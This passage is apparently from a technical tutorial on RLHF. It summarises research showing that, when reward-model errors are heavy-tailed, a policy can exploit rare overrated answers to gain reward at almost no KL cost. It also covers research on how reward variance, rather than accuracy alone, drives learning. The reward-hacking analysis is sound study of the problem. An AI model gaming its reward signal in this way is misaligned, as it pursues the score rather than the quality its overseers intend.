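The worst case arises when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, which means that huge errors are rare but the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true quality plus an error and show that what a KL penalty can do about the error depends on whether its tails are heavy. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

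Suppose one answer in a million has an error of 1,000 points, and one in ten billion an error of 100,000 points. A policy has two easy ways to gain about 10 points of reward:

| Answer the policy favours | How often it writes it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 10 points | 0.08 nats |
| One in ten billion | 0.01% | 10 points | 0.0013 nats |

In the second row, the policy is almost identical to the reference policy, so true quality is almost unchanged, yet the reward is much higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach any average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. A KL penalty can't rule out such policies because it is almost zero for them. They find much the same result for a policy that keeps only answers whose reward exceeds a high threshold,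 so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of one point, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50 nats, so a policy can't achieve it by writing a few answers with extreme scores.

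Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but a sensible policy writes nothing like those strings. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Ordinary selection among answers would gain far more at the same divergence.

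Light tails may be part of the reason why RLHF works, but the theorem requires errors that are independent of true quality, and real reward models overrate particular features, such as length. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and two small models are little evidence about InstructGPT's reward model. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF succeeds with flawed rewards. Their worst case also shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it. PPO learns from answers it has sampled, so in a run of 256,000 answers it would probably never come across an error that occurs once in ten billion.

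### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers to a prompt are spread:

reward variance = E[ ( r(x, y) − average reward )² ], with y from the policy.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate even if its scores have almost no variance. The four notes to the neighbour have true qualities of 1.8, 0.9, −0.4 and −2.0. Two reward models could both score them on a scale from −1 to 1. One puts the notes in the right order but gives them nearly equal scores, because it uses the rest of its scale for random characters, which the policy never writes. The other wrongly puts the rude note above the preachy one but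 gives the four notes clearly different scores.

| | Probability | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A (friendly and complete) | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Score of B (polite but preachy) | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Score of C (rude) | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Score of D (a list of writing exercises) | 0.1 | 0.97 | −1.0 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| Average true quality after one update | | 0.713 | 0.865 |

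The last row uses the earlier formula for the push that a reward gives each answer. True quality starts at 0.71, and one update with the less accurate model raises it more than 50 times as much as one update with the accurate model.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training in general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of about 3,900, so this minimum time is about 16 times as long for the accurate model. The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score, and to any policy that writes one token at a time, as language models do. It assumes very small updates calculated without sampling error.

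They also prove that, for any starting policy of a simplified kind with a separate adjustable number for every answer, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow and another that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly but makes progress fast. The inaccurate model can do this by giving one good answer a much higher score than all the others. They prove too that a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another, because it may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy writes but similar scores to the other's. These results don't affect best-of-n, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

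In the main experiment, an existing reward model provided the true reward. The team trained other reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of answer pairs from a public dataset and pairs sampled from the starting policy (a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model). They also made a version of the true reward that ranked the answers in the same order but gave them closer scores. All the models' scores had the same overall scale.

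| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, learned reward models even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but there were only a handful of reward models, and one was designed to be accurate and unhelpful.

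Higher variance also makes a policy learn the reward model's mistakes faster. With longer training against a learned reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, policies trained against the one with the highest variance gained the most on its score, but that model was inaccurate, and their true quality did not improve accordingly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem of low variance, because it also magnifies the sampling noise, and in early trials it made no difference to the results.

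The table also suggests that OpenAI had its labellers compare the right kind of answers. The reward model trained only on the policy's own answers had the lowest accuracy on the public dataset, so a standard benchmark would have ranked it last. But it was the most accurate of the learned models on the answers that mattered for training, and it separated those answers best. InstructGPT's reward model should likewise have given a clear signal early in training, when the policy's answers still resembled the ones labellers had ranked. A short PPO run could then make most of its progress before the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers mattered much.
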